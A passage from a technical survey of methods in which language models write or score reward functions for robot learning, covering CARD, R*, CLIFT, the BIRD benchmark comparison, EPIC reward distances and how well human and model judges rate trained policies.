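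To see whether better weights were enough, the team adjusted the weights of the final rewards from two poor searches in this way and trained new drivers. One driver improved. The other finished in a better position than before but collided with other cars more than the driver trained on the best reward, even though its own reward now correlated almost perfectly with the best one on the recordings. Tien and colleagues' accurate reward models had the same problem.

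### Using preferences to change the code

The racing filter uses preferences only to keep or drop a candidate. Three related systems also use them to improve the code.

CARD, the system in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, has GPT-4 write one reward at a time. It trains a policy under the first reward and sorts the recorded trajectories into successes and failures. Each later reward passes if it gives successes a higher average reward per step than failures in more than 80% of comparisons. Otherwise, CARD skips training and tells GPT-4 what share of the comparisons were correct, with details of two trajectories as an example.

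On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, CARD's rewards did about as well as the experts' on seven and better on three. CARD used about 14,200 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, because it wrote three programs instead of 96. The check itself can save at most one training run per search in this set-up, because there are only two revisions and the system needs trained policies from the first and last rewards.

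Unlike the racing system, CARD depends on a trusted score, because its preferences come from the simulator's success test. It also needs both successes and failures, so it has nothing to compare if the first policy never completes the task.

In tests on three tasks, removing the feedback about failed checks made the final policies worse. In the door-unlocking task, GPT-4 first wrote a reward for turning the lock, which didn't help. After feedback that successes should score above failures, it replaced this term with a bonus of 10 for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably. But a bonus like this also makes the check easier to pass. If it is large enough, successes will score above failures even when the other terms guide the robot poorly toward completing the task.

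*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes R\*, an extension of Eureka in which a language model writes critics as short programs. R\* directly adjusts the constants in each candidate reward's code to match the critics' choices, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. It also makes a quarter of each batch by copying a term from one stored reward into another, without using the language model.

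Such an adjustment can reverse how the five-line cube reward ranks two policies. The original reward gives a return of 12 to the policy that grips the cube without lifting it and 4 to the policy that lifts late. Suppose a critic prefers the late lift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gives that choice a probability of only 0.0003. Raising the weight on lifting from 0.4 to 2.0 changes the returns to −20 and −12, which raises the probability to 0.9997. However, changing the numbers can't add a condition that the code lacks, such as counting the cube's height only while the robot is holding it.

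The critics are also code written by a language model, so they could share the candidates' mistakes. R\* limits this risk by using the benchmark score to choose the winning reward. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared the methods, training 40 policies per search, R\* was not consistently better than Eureka.

*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) adjusts the constants in a reward function while a single policy trains. GPT-4 first writes the function with all its constants as parameters. At regular intervals, such as every 10,000 training steps, the system takes up to ten trajectories, half from the current policy and half from its earlier experience. It describes each one in text, and GPT-4 ranks them.

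The system compares this ranking with the reward function's ranking. It then searches for new parameters that correct the pairs where the two disagree, while preserving a sample of the pairs where they agree. It accepts the new parameters only if they reduce the disagreement.

When the rankings already match but the robot still rarely succeeds, GPT-4 suggests which parameters to raise or lower. The system uses only the direction of each suggestion, because language models are poor at choosing exact values. It also checks that the change doesn't create new disagreements.

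On five of six manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on expert rewards. On the sixth, pushing a chair, they did much better. The expert reward's success rate peaked at 35%, while GPT-4's reward reached 69% with its original numbers. Matching the rankings raised this to 74%, using the suggested directions alone raised it to 76%, and doing both raised it to 84%. Results varied by 10 to 16 percentage points between runs, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed.

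Zeng and colleagues also report a large advantage over Eureka on two tasks with robot hands. Their method opened a door 100% of the time and scissors 95% of the time, while Eureka's success rate stayed near zero on both. But they gave Eureka's policies only five rounds of training updates before scoring them, and they note that these tasks often need hundreds or thousands before the success rate rises. Nearly every policy scored zero, so Eureka had no useful scores to select by.

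A more basic weakness is that the text GPT-4 ranks contains only the quantities the reward function uses. If the reward function doesn't include grip force, neither does the description, and the two rankings can agree perfectly while the robot crushes the object. The descriptions also cover only the last step of each trajectory. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out tasks where the path matters, such as walking in an S shape.

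### A check that every candidate passed

A check before training is useful only if some candidates fail it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a lenient check tried during the development of its own search method. Each new reward had to give a higher return to recordings of a scripted expert, which could solve each robot-arm task, than to a policy that moved at random. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates and was later removed.

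The system also showed the expert recordings' rewards to the language model and the judge, so the verifier could have helped without rejecting anything, but the evidence that it did is weak. In one pair of set-ups that differed only in whether they used the verifier, the average success rate was the same. In another pair, the rate was 12 percentage points lower without the verifier, but the margins of error overlapped.

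Every reward passed because a random policy rarely touches anything, while an expert reaches the object, grips it and finishes the task. Almost any term that a language model would include favours the expert, so a reward can contain a serious error and still rank the expert above the random policy.

Suppose the five-line cube reward had the wrong sign on its lifting term, so that it rewarded the robot for keeping the cube away from the target height. These are the returns over 100 steps, assuming for simplicity that the random policy hovers 10 centimetres from the cube and that the other two policies grip it immediately:

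| Behaviour | Correct sign | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement near the cube | −12 | 4 |
| Gripping the cube but leaving it on the table | 12 | 28 |
| Lifting the cube straight to the target | 20 | 20 |

With the wrong sign, the expert still scores 20 and the random policy only 4, so the reward passes. But a policy that leaves the cube on the table now scores 28, so a policy trained on this reward would learn never to lift it. Comparing the last two rows would reveal the error, because both policies reach and grip the cube and their scores differ only in the lifting term.

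The main reason to compare similar, competent trajectories is that the fewer ways two trajectories differ, the more precisely the result tests a particular part of the reward. Such pairs also resemble those that matter late in training, when the policy can already do most of the task and the reward has to distinguish a good attempt from a slightly better one.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. If half of all candidates order a pair correctly, checking a candidate against that pair provides one bit of information. The expert-against-random check has produced 600 passes and no failures, so its true rejection rate is probably below 0.5%. At such a low rate, each check provides less than 0.05 bits, so it would take more than 20 such checks to equal one good comparison, even if each tested something different.

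But close pairs are harder to label. In the Gran Turismo tests, GPT-4.1 disagreed with people on about a quarter of pairs. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a pair that divides the candidates evenly provides 0.19 bits of information, still about four times as much as the easy check. The labels may be even less accurate for the best policies, because *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that a vision-language model's ratings were furthest from the benchmark score when that score was high.

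A wrong stored label also counts against every candidate that orders the pair correctly, so writing more candidates doesn't average out the error. It would help to include several close pairs that test the same point, and to have people label the pairs that are hardest for the model. Some easier pairs are still worth keeping, because a reward also has to guide a robot that can't yet do the task, and comparisons between expert attempts barely test whether the reward can do this.

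## CLIFT: preferences that select reward labels for a humanoid robot

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues have a vision-language model score every frame of a robot video several times, and use a person's comparisons to help decide which list of scores to keep. The method involves no reward code, unlike the Gran Turismo filter, which uses stored preferences to choose among programs. The robot is a Unitree G1, a physical humanoid with two arms and multi-fingered hands.

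The policy is Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Outside users can't see or change its weights. They can only upload examples of what the robot saw and what it did next, and get back a version trained to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). This training doesn't accept a reward function, so CLIFT has to turn rewards into labels on the examples.

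They chose three tasks: packing an object into a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier while the other hand holds the carrier steady, and passing a plate from one hand to the other before putting it down. For each task, they trained the first policy on two hours of demonstrations by a person controlling the robot through a virtual-reality headset.

### Twelve score sequences per recording

The reward stage runs once, before the robot starts to practise:

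1. The team pools recordings of the human-controlled robot, including failed attempts, with recordings of the first policy, and samples 100 pairs.
2. One expert watches each pair side by side from three cameras. The expert picks the attempt that does the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts.
3. GPT-5.5 scores each recording 12 times, giving every frame a number from 0 to 100.
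4. The system keeps one of the 12 sequences for each recording.
5. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, learns to reproduce the kept scores. It then serves as the reward model for all three tasks.

In step 4, the system adds up each sequence to get a return and looks for the choice that agrees with as many of the expert's answers as possible:

$$\max_{k} \sum_{A \succ B} \mathbf{1}\big[G_A^{(k_A)} > G_B^{(k_B)}\big]$$

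Here $k_A$ is the index of the sequence kept for recording $A$, and $G_A^{(k_A)}$ is its return. The sum counts the pairs in which the recording the expert preferred gets the higher return.

Unlike Robometer, which trains on its comparisons directly, CLIFT uses the expert's comparisons only to select reward labels. It then trains Qwen3-VL to minimise the squared difference between the model's scores and the selected labels, using 32 frames from each of about 200 recordings. That gives roughly 6,400 labelled frames, which would be tedious to score by hand.

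People also influence the scores through the prompt, where the user lists milestones for each task, with a score for each, and "hard failures" that force a frame's score to zero. This is close to a hand-written reward function in ordinary language, so the prompt gives GPT-5.5 a good deal of information about what the user wants before any comparisons are used.

GPT-5.5, which writes the candidate scores, gets the frames in random order. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced this shuffling to make the model look at each frame, after finding that simply prompting a model with video frames gave no meaningful estimates of progress. But shuffling makes jerky movement hard to detect, and the prompt tells GPT-5.5 to judge each frame purely on its visual content. The scores can therefore barely reflect how smooth the motion is, even though the expert was asked to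 prefer smoother motion.

### Labelling short stretches of movement

The policy plans movement in 1.6-second segments called action chunks. After the robot has practised, the system labels every chunk as positive or negative. It adds up the reward model's scores over the 1.8 seconds from the start of the chunk, with later scores counting slightly less. It then searches the other recordings for moments that looked similar and computes the same sum for each. The chunk is positive if its sum is in the top 30% of this comparison group.

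Suppose a chunk scores 40. If the bottle has just tipped over and similar moments led to scores between 5 and 35, the chunk is positive. If the bottle is already in the hand and similar moments led to scores between 50 and 90, it is negative. A failed attempt can therefore supply positive examples, and a successful one negative examples.

The next round of fine-tuning uses all the chunks and their labels, along with the original demonstrations, which are always labeled positive. When the robot is next deployed, the policy receives the "positive" label as part of its input, so it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

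The policy imitates chunks that the robot has already carried out, so it has less opportunity to learn extreme behaviour, like the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments, than a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's output. An error that raises every score in a comparison group by the same amount also doesn't change the labels. However, the rule marks roughly the best 30% of a group as positive even if everything in the group was bad.

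### Success on the robot

Chen and colleagues ran two cycles of practice and fine-tuning, with 100 attempts per task in each cycle. They applied the same procedure and reward model to π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence whose weights are public. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts, in per cent. The last column lists other values that the paper later gives for the same models.

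| Model and task | Before | After two cycles | Values given later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, box packing | 93 | 100 | – |
| Gemini, bottle insertion | 70 | 98 | 88 and 93 |
| Gemini, plate handover | 53 | 96 | 84 |
| π0.5, box packing | 59 | 76 | – |
| π0.5, bottle insertion | 50 | 56 | 46 |
| π0.5, plate handover | 5 | 30 | 46 |

The 84% may belong to a simpler version of the method, which keeps only the 30% of attempts with the highest total reward. The paper reports about 84% for that version on the plate task. The other conflicts have no similar explanation, and the appendices contain no table of results that would resolve them. The conflicts matter most for π0.5. If its final score on bottle insertion was 46%, practice did not help it, and even a rise from 50% to 56% is small enough to be chance.

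The conflicting values also make a secondary claim uncertain. The team built a version of π0.5 that feeds the labels directly into the network's internal layers, which is possible only with open weights. This version scored 40% on the plate task, which is better than the ordinary version if the ordinary version scored 30%, but worse if it scored 46%. Gemini outperforms π0.5 whichever values are right. The team attributes this to broader pretraining, though the models also differ in design and size. Two of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

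Gemini's gains on the two harder tasks are far too large to be luck, but they were measured on a few object layouts that the robot had practised on. The team fixed six starting layouts for box packing, ten for the bottle and five for the plate, and used them both to collect the practice data and to test the robot. If they spread the attempts evenly, the final plate policy had learned from 40 attempts at each test layout. How well it would do with the plate somewhere else is unknown.

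The robot learned things that nobody had shown it. It nudged the box into a better position before grasping it, and it tried again after a failed insertion. π0.5 often carried on with an empty hand. The chunk labels should encourage retrying, because most of what follows a failed insertion scores poorly and a fresh approach scores better by comparison.

None of this isolates the effect of the human preferences. The paper compares labelling every chunk with keeping whole attempts, and labelling chunks did better on the plate task (96% against about 84%), but both versions use the same reward model. The paper doesn't test a version trained on score sequences picked without the expert's answers, or one that uses plain success and failure, which the team recorded for every attempt. Chen and colleagues object that success labels ignore the quality of the movement, but they also measure only success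 at the end, so we can't tell whether the robot became smoother or safer, as the preferences were supposed to make it.

### How easily the comparisons are satisfied

The 100 pairs contain about 200 recordings, so nearly every recording appears in only one pair, and the system can treat each pair almost separately. It has 12 sequences for each recording, which gives 144 combinations per pair, and it needs only one in which the preferred recording has the higher return.

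Consider a smaller case, in which each recording has three sequences. The expert prefers recording A. GPT-5.5's returns are 510, 540 and 570 for A, and 550, 580 and 590 for recording B. These returns evidently favor B, which is ahead in eight of the nine combinations. The system keeps 570 for A and 550 for B, the only combination that puts A ahead, so the pair now counts as agreeing with the expert.

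With 12 sequences each for A and B, a pair fails only if every return for A is at or below every return for B. If GPT-5.5's returns for both recordings were random draws from the same distribution, this would happen about once in 2.7 million pairs. So even scores with no connection to quality would almost certainly match all 100 of the expert's answers.

The selection step comes from work in which Tian, also a co-author of *CLIFT*, and colleagues gave a reward model examples of failures. In that version, each of ten samples scored both recordings in a pair, so the method had ten chances of a match and could not mix sequences from different samples. The next table compares the two versions, assuming that returns are independent and normally distributed with the same spread for both recordings. The first column shows how much higher the model scores the wrong recording on average, in standard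 deviations of its repeated returns. The other columns show the chance of agreeing with the person.

| Average error | One random sequence each | Best of 10 joint samples | Best of 144 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 24% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 8% | 56% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 61% |

In the third row, the model ranks the pair wrongly 92% of the time, and the *CLIFT* procedure can still find a matching combination in 95% of such cases. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 pairs matched, but a high number would be weak evidence about the scores.

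All this depends on how much GPT-5.5's 12 sequences differ. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) asked vision-language models to rate robot videos from 1 to 5, and found that repeating the same request changed the scores much less than rewording the instruction did. Those were single ratings of whole videos, so frame-by-frame scores may behave differently. But if the 12 sequences are also close together, a confident mistake could be five or ten standard deviations in size, and selection could do almost nothing, because no combination of the sequences would correct it. Rewording the prompt for each sample would produce more varied candidates. However, more variation makes the human preferences easier to satisfy, and they are already easy to satisfy with one comparison per recording.

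The expert's answers have some influence on the labels. If GPT-5.5 rates two recordings equally on average, and the system picks at random among the combinations that agree with the expert, the preferred recording's return is about 0.56 standard deviations above its average, and the other's is the same distance below. If repeated scorings vary by 5 points per frame, the labels move by about 3 points out of 100 in the direction the expert's answer indicates. Qwen3-VL could learn this shift if it is consistent across many recordings, but it is a small correction to scores that come mostly from GPT-5.5 and the written rubric.

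The comparisons also contain no information about when things went wrong. Suppose the robot drops the plate halfway through a ten-frame recording. One reward sequence gives 60 to each of the first five frames and 0 to the rest, while another gives 30 to every frame. Both have a return of 300, so they fit exactly the same comparisons, but only the first reflects when the drop happened. *CLIFT* gets its best results by labelling individual chunks, and those labels depend on this timing, so the preferences can't check the part of the reward that matters most.

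Tian and colleagues did not try sequences chosen at random, so their results don't show whether selection helps. Their gain in accuracy may come from showing the model any frame-by-frame scoring of a failure. *CLIFT* also cites *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) as a source for the step. That method mainly uses comparisons to retrain the network that processes the images, then computes rewards from the network's features. Collecting 200 rankings for one task on a real robot took about a day, which is why a team would want to get by with few comparisons.

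*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) edits scores to agree with comparisons. Suppose the comparisons rank four recordings from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to get 1, 3, 3 and 5. It leaves scores that already fit the order unchanged, and it doesn't rely on sampling scores that happen to agree with the comparisons. In the paper's training data, whose labels came mostly from a larger model, about 20% of the comparisons contradicted the scores before editing and none did afterwards.

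The agreement only partly carried over to new examples. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the corrected data, its scores agreed with its own comparisons on 72% of test pairs. That was higher than RoboReward-4B's 57% but well below the 100% on the training data, which the editing guarantees.

Chen and colleagues could run a similar test on their existing data. They could hold out 20 of the 100 pairs, select and train on the other 80, and check how often the reward model ranks the held-out pairs as the expert did, repeating this five times to cover all 100. Because recordings rarely appear in more than one pair, most of the held-out videos would be new to the model. Repeating the test with one of the 12 sequences picked at random would show how much the expert's 100 answers improved the reward.

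## BIRD: reward-design methods compared under equal conditions

The teams behind these systems mostly tested their own work, and each chose its own tasks, language model, learning algorithm and number of training runs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 preprint by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, removes most of these differences. The team built BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), a program that represents each reward-design method as a list of settings, such as how many rewards to write per round and how to pick a winner. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it, so small differences in details such as how they break ties can't affect the comparison.

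*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* expresses 14 published methods in this form and compares six of them: Eureka, REvolve, R\*, CARD, RF-Agent and RDA. RF-Agent keeps its trained rewards in a tree that records which reward led to which, and can return to a promising branch later. RDA picks winners without scores from the benchmark.

Each search trains 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except in CARD, which produces one reward at a time and trains only four policies. Claude Opus 5 writes every reward, and all methods use the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks. For the two simplest groups, the team chose a modest algorithm because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward.

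Equal conditions also mean that methods run with settings their designers didn't choose. Eureka and REvolve get eight candidates per round instead of 16, and REvolve has three groups of programs instead of 13.

The 21 tasks come from four sets of simulated tasks:

| Tasks | What ranks candidates in methods that use a score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: 10 robot-arm tasks | Success test | Share of episodes that pass the success test |
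| MuJoCo: 5 movement and balancing tasks | Return under the reference reward | A physical quantity, such as distance covered |
| Assistax: 4 tasks that assist a person, such as feeding | Return under the reference reward | Share of time the tool is on target with suitable contact force |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | Return under the reference reward | Average forward speed relative to 1 metre per second, with a condition for crawling |

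On Meta-World, methods that use a score select rewards with the same measure on which the methods are later compared. On the other 11 tasks, they use the expert's reward for selection, and the methods are compared on a separate measure.

### RDA: a video judge in place of the score

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced Eureka's trusted score with a vision-language model that looks at the robot. (The first author is Hojoon Lee. Kimin Lee is the first author of PEBBLE.) Their system, RDA, works like this:

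1. GPT-5 splits the written instruction into subtasks.
2. It writes four or eight reward functions, each a weighted sum of terms that correspond to the subtasks.
3. The system trains a policy under each function and records several episodes.
4. GPT-5 examines images from each episode, along with the values of the reward terms, and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason.
5. The reward with the highest average score wins. GPT-5 revises the subtasks if necessary, then the code, and the cycle continues for five rounds.

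In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the robot moved the package by leaning its torso on it. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5 and rewrote that subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. The new code multiplies the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the robot gets no reward for moving the package. Multiplying by the average would have given it 40% of the reward.

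The policy already delivered the package every time in an early round, so a success rate couldn't have revealed the problem. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured alignment, or how well the behaviour followed the instruction. They compared RDA with Eureka and with policies trained directly on the benchmarks' own dense rewards. These are averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
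|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA's clearest advantage is in alignment on the humanoid tasks, but GPT-4.1 rated the alignment, and no people checked its ratings. RDA chose its policies using another vision-language model from the same company, so the two models could make the same mistakes.

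RDA also depends on a trusted test, although it doesn't use one to choose the winner. GPT-5 receives the simulator's success condition and instructions to give a large bonus for meeting it. In a reward for plugging in a charger, that bonus has a weight of 8, while the other terms have weights between 0.3 and 2.

The video analysis seems to matter. On the charger and package tasks, Eureka's average alignment was 0.31. Starting each policy from the best one so far raised it to 0.35, and when Lee and colleagues added the analysis, it rose to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks raised alignment only slightly, to 0.84, but increased the success rate from 0.83 to 1.0.

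### REvolve leads without its voters

In the BIRD comparison, REvolve performed best of the six published methods on three of the four sets of tasks and came behind RDA on HumanoidBench. None of the other five methods consistently beat another by more than the margin of error.

BIRD runs the automatic version of REvolve, which ranks candidates by the success test or the reference reward instead of by human votes. REvolve's lead is therefore evidence about the rest of its search, not about the value of human votes, and it doesn't show which part of the search helps. In Hazra and colleagues' own driving tests, most of the improvement came from keeping many programs. But when the BIRD team gave other methods a population of 16 programs, or split their programs into two groups, neither change clearly helped. REvolve also differs from Eureka in giving the language model an outline of the simulator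 instead of its full source code.

CARD used a tenth as much training as the other methods. It did worse than they did on both sets of tasks where it was tested, but by less than the difference in training would suggest. Extra candidates therefore seem to bring diminishing returns.

To rank the methods overall, the team compared every search by one method with every search by another on the same task. Each method had ten searches, so each pair of methods had 100 comparisons per task. The search with the higher benchmark score won, and the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the wins to get ratings. The ratings don't depend on the size of the difference in scores, so a method that always scores 0.81 against 0.80 gets the same credit as one that always scores 0.90 against 0.10.

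The margins of error account for chance variation in the searches but treat the 21 tasks as fixed, so the methods' order could change on other tasks. It could also change if a different language model wrote the rewards, since the team used only one. All the benchmarks are public, so Claude Opus 5 may have seen information about the tasks during training. The comparison leaves out eight of the 14 methods and covers only robot control.

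### Four useful settings out of thirty

The methods differ in many ways at once, so the team also tested 30 settings individually. They turned each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, ran five searches per combination on nine tasks, and measured the effect as

$$\Delta = \frac{F_{\text{with}} - F_{\text{without}}}{\text{standard deviation of the baseline methods' scores}}$$

If a setting raises success from 50% to 56% and the baseline scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the setting's effect is 0.3.

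Only four settings clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the highest return under the candidate reward at any point in training, instead of the final version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

The other 26 include advice on writing rewards, statistics on individual reward terms and several of the team's own ideas. Even if no setting had any effect, about one in 40 would have a 95% interval showing a benefit, so one of the four successes could be luck. With only nine tasks, a modest benefit could also go unnoticed.

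The first setting gave the clearest benefit. BIRD pauses most training runs up to 20 times to test the policy, and a policy can get worse after its best point. Choosing the version with the highest return under the candidate reward requires no trusted score, but it relies on that reward to rank imperfect policies correctly. With the five-line cube reward, this rule would keep a version that never lifts the cube over one that lifts it late.

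The team also used Eureka to test how to split a fixed number of candidates across rounds. With 16 candidates, the split made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single batch of 16 without feedback did worst.

With 80 candidates, working without feedback was no longer a disadvantage. A single open-loop batch of 80 scored 0.01 higher on average than five rounds of 16 with feedback, and 0.04 higher on the three hardest tasks, but both differences were within the margin of error. Feedback may therefore help most when there are few candidates. A larger batch is useful only if there is a way to identify its best reward, and this test used the success rate to do that.

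### ERA-U and ERA-S

The team then looked for a better method that ranks rewards without a score. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods hadn't mastered. The result, ERA-U, adds five settings to RDA:

- The language model describes the idea behind a reward before writing the code.
- The system keeps the version of each policy with the highest return under its own reward.
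- The judge gives scores on a continuous scale.
- The judge sees measurements of the robot's state as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

ERA-U's success rate on the four tasks was 21 percentage points above RDA's, with an uncertainty range of 11 to 32 points. The configuration on which the team based ERA-U was only one point above RDA, but it used about a third of the training. It is hard to say which changes produced the gain, because the last step kept the best version of each policy, turned off early stopping and increased the training all at once.

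ERA-U never receives the benchmark score during a search, but the researchers used success rates to decide which settings to keep, so the method got some indirect help from a trusted score. They also checked the result on tasks they hadn't used to choose settings.

ERA-S is the same method with one setting changed and no further tuning. It ranks candidates by the success test or the reference reward. In the overall ranking, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and this order held when the team removed all seven tasks it had used during development. However, one sentence in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* places ERA-U above every score-based method except REvolve, so it is less certain that ERA-U ranks above REvolve. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA.

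ERA-S had the highest average score on nine of the 20 tasks that remain after excluding one that every method solved perfectly. ERA-U led on three, the two tied for first on one, and published methods led on the other seven. The team presents ERA-S and ERA-U as evidence that a small search over simple settings can produce good results, and expects further search to find better methods.

### Distance from the expert's reward

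ERA-U's ranking shows that a search can produce good policies without using the expert's reward. The search might still arrive at a reward similar to the expert's, so BIRD checks for this using the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which measures how different two reward functions are.

Comparing reward functions by the policies they produce can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. Both rankings lead the robot to A, so the error doesn't show until A is unavailable and the robot chooses C instead of B. Comparing the rewards' values directly doesn't work either, because two rewards can have different scales, or different shaping terms of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and still favour the same behaviour.

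EPIC first removes the shaping. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, it calculates

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are randomly drawn states and actions. Suppose a designer adds shaping that raises $\Phi(s)$ by 1. The first term falls by 1, but subtracting $R(s,A,S')$ adds 1 back. The second term cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last removes any constant.

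The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

BIRD used EPIC to measure how far the best reward from each round of Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method was from the reference reward. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 for Eureka, RDA and CARD, and about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.92 and 0.82. Random rewards had a distance of 0.65. On MuJoCo, the methods' distances were between 0.3 and 0.45.

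Later rounds generally didn't bring the rewards closer. Between the first and last rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards were hardly better than random.

Closeness to the expert's reward didn't predict performance either. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached 0.4, positive or negative, on individual tasks. The searches therefore improved the policies without recovering the expert's reward. Eureka's best cabinet reward is an extreme case, since it correlated negatively with the expert's.

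Gleave and colleagues had found that distance did predict performance. In their maze task, reward models at a distance of about 0.1 or less produced near-expert policies, while those at 0.4 or more produced poor ones. Most of BIRD's distances are between these two values. A large distance also doesn't imply that a reward is bad. The theory guarantees only that the best policies under two rewards are about equally good when the distance between the rewards is very small and the sampled steps cover what the policies do.

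BIRD samples steps only from policies that can already do the task, which is a weakness in its measurement. Gleave and colleagues showed the danger with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On steps from an expert, who never goes there, Mirage's distance from the true reward was less than 0.0001. When they mixed in random behaviour, the distance rose to 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst reward models.

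BIRD's distances could therefore miss serious faults in how a reward treats failed attempts. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a different objection, which is that the random pairs of states in EPIC's first step include moves that never occurred in training, where a learned reward's values are inaccurate. Reward code has no training data, but an impossible move, such as a cube jumping across the table, could still distort a term that depends on speed.

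### High scores and strange movement

Two of the preprint's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They gave one rating for whether the robot completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, another for whether it did so naturally. The table compares the completion ratings with the scores for the same episodes, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
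|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

For HumanoidBench, the score here is the return under the reference reward divided by the return that counts as success. The correlations for the last two groups are uncertain, and the interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76.

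A low correlation can mean that either the score or the person is wrong. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark, apparently because a tool held near the right place looks like a success from the camera's distance. One policy for scratching an itch got a high return under the reference reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough to cause severe pain, but force doesn't show in a video. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences.

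On HumanoidBench, the problem seems to be the score. The raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, always with high confidence. Nine unnatural policies still earned more than 75% of the reference reward. Reinforcement learning sometimes finds odd solutions, so the team tested whether the learning algorithm was the cause by writing two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the nine trained policies, so a policy can earn a high reference reward without walking or crawling.

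The methods that use a score chose their HumanoidBench rewards with this faulty measure. RDA did not, and it beat REvolve there, but two tasks are too few to show that the measure explains the result.

The two raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). Only 24 clips had completion ratings from both, and only 17 had naturalness ratings from both. As authors, the raters also knew the tasks better than most people would. Measuring how often high-scoring policies behave strangely would take a larger study with outside raters, but recognising the hopping and rocking as strange doesn't require such fine judgments.

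Claude Opus 5 also judged the clips. On policies with high benchmark scores, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice its error on weaker policies, while the human error stayed near 0.23 throughout. The team suggests that a search guided by such a judge works less well as policies improve. That is plausible, but the error figures don't establish it, because a judge that rated every good policy 0.4 too low would have a large error and still rank them perfectly.

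Some of the judge's mistakes came from its inputs. Certain camera angles hid the outcome of the task. The judge scored those clips anyway, and the team had to render them again. Some task descriptions were also inaccurate. In both cases, the judge could not recover the missing facts. The team recommends giving a judge the measurements it needs, such as speed for a running task.

### What it means to match an expert's reward

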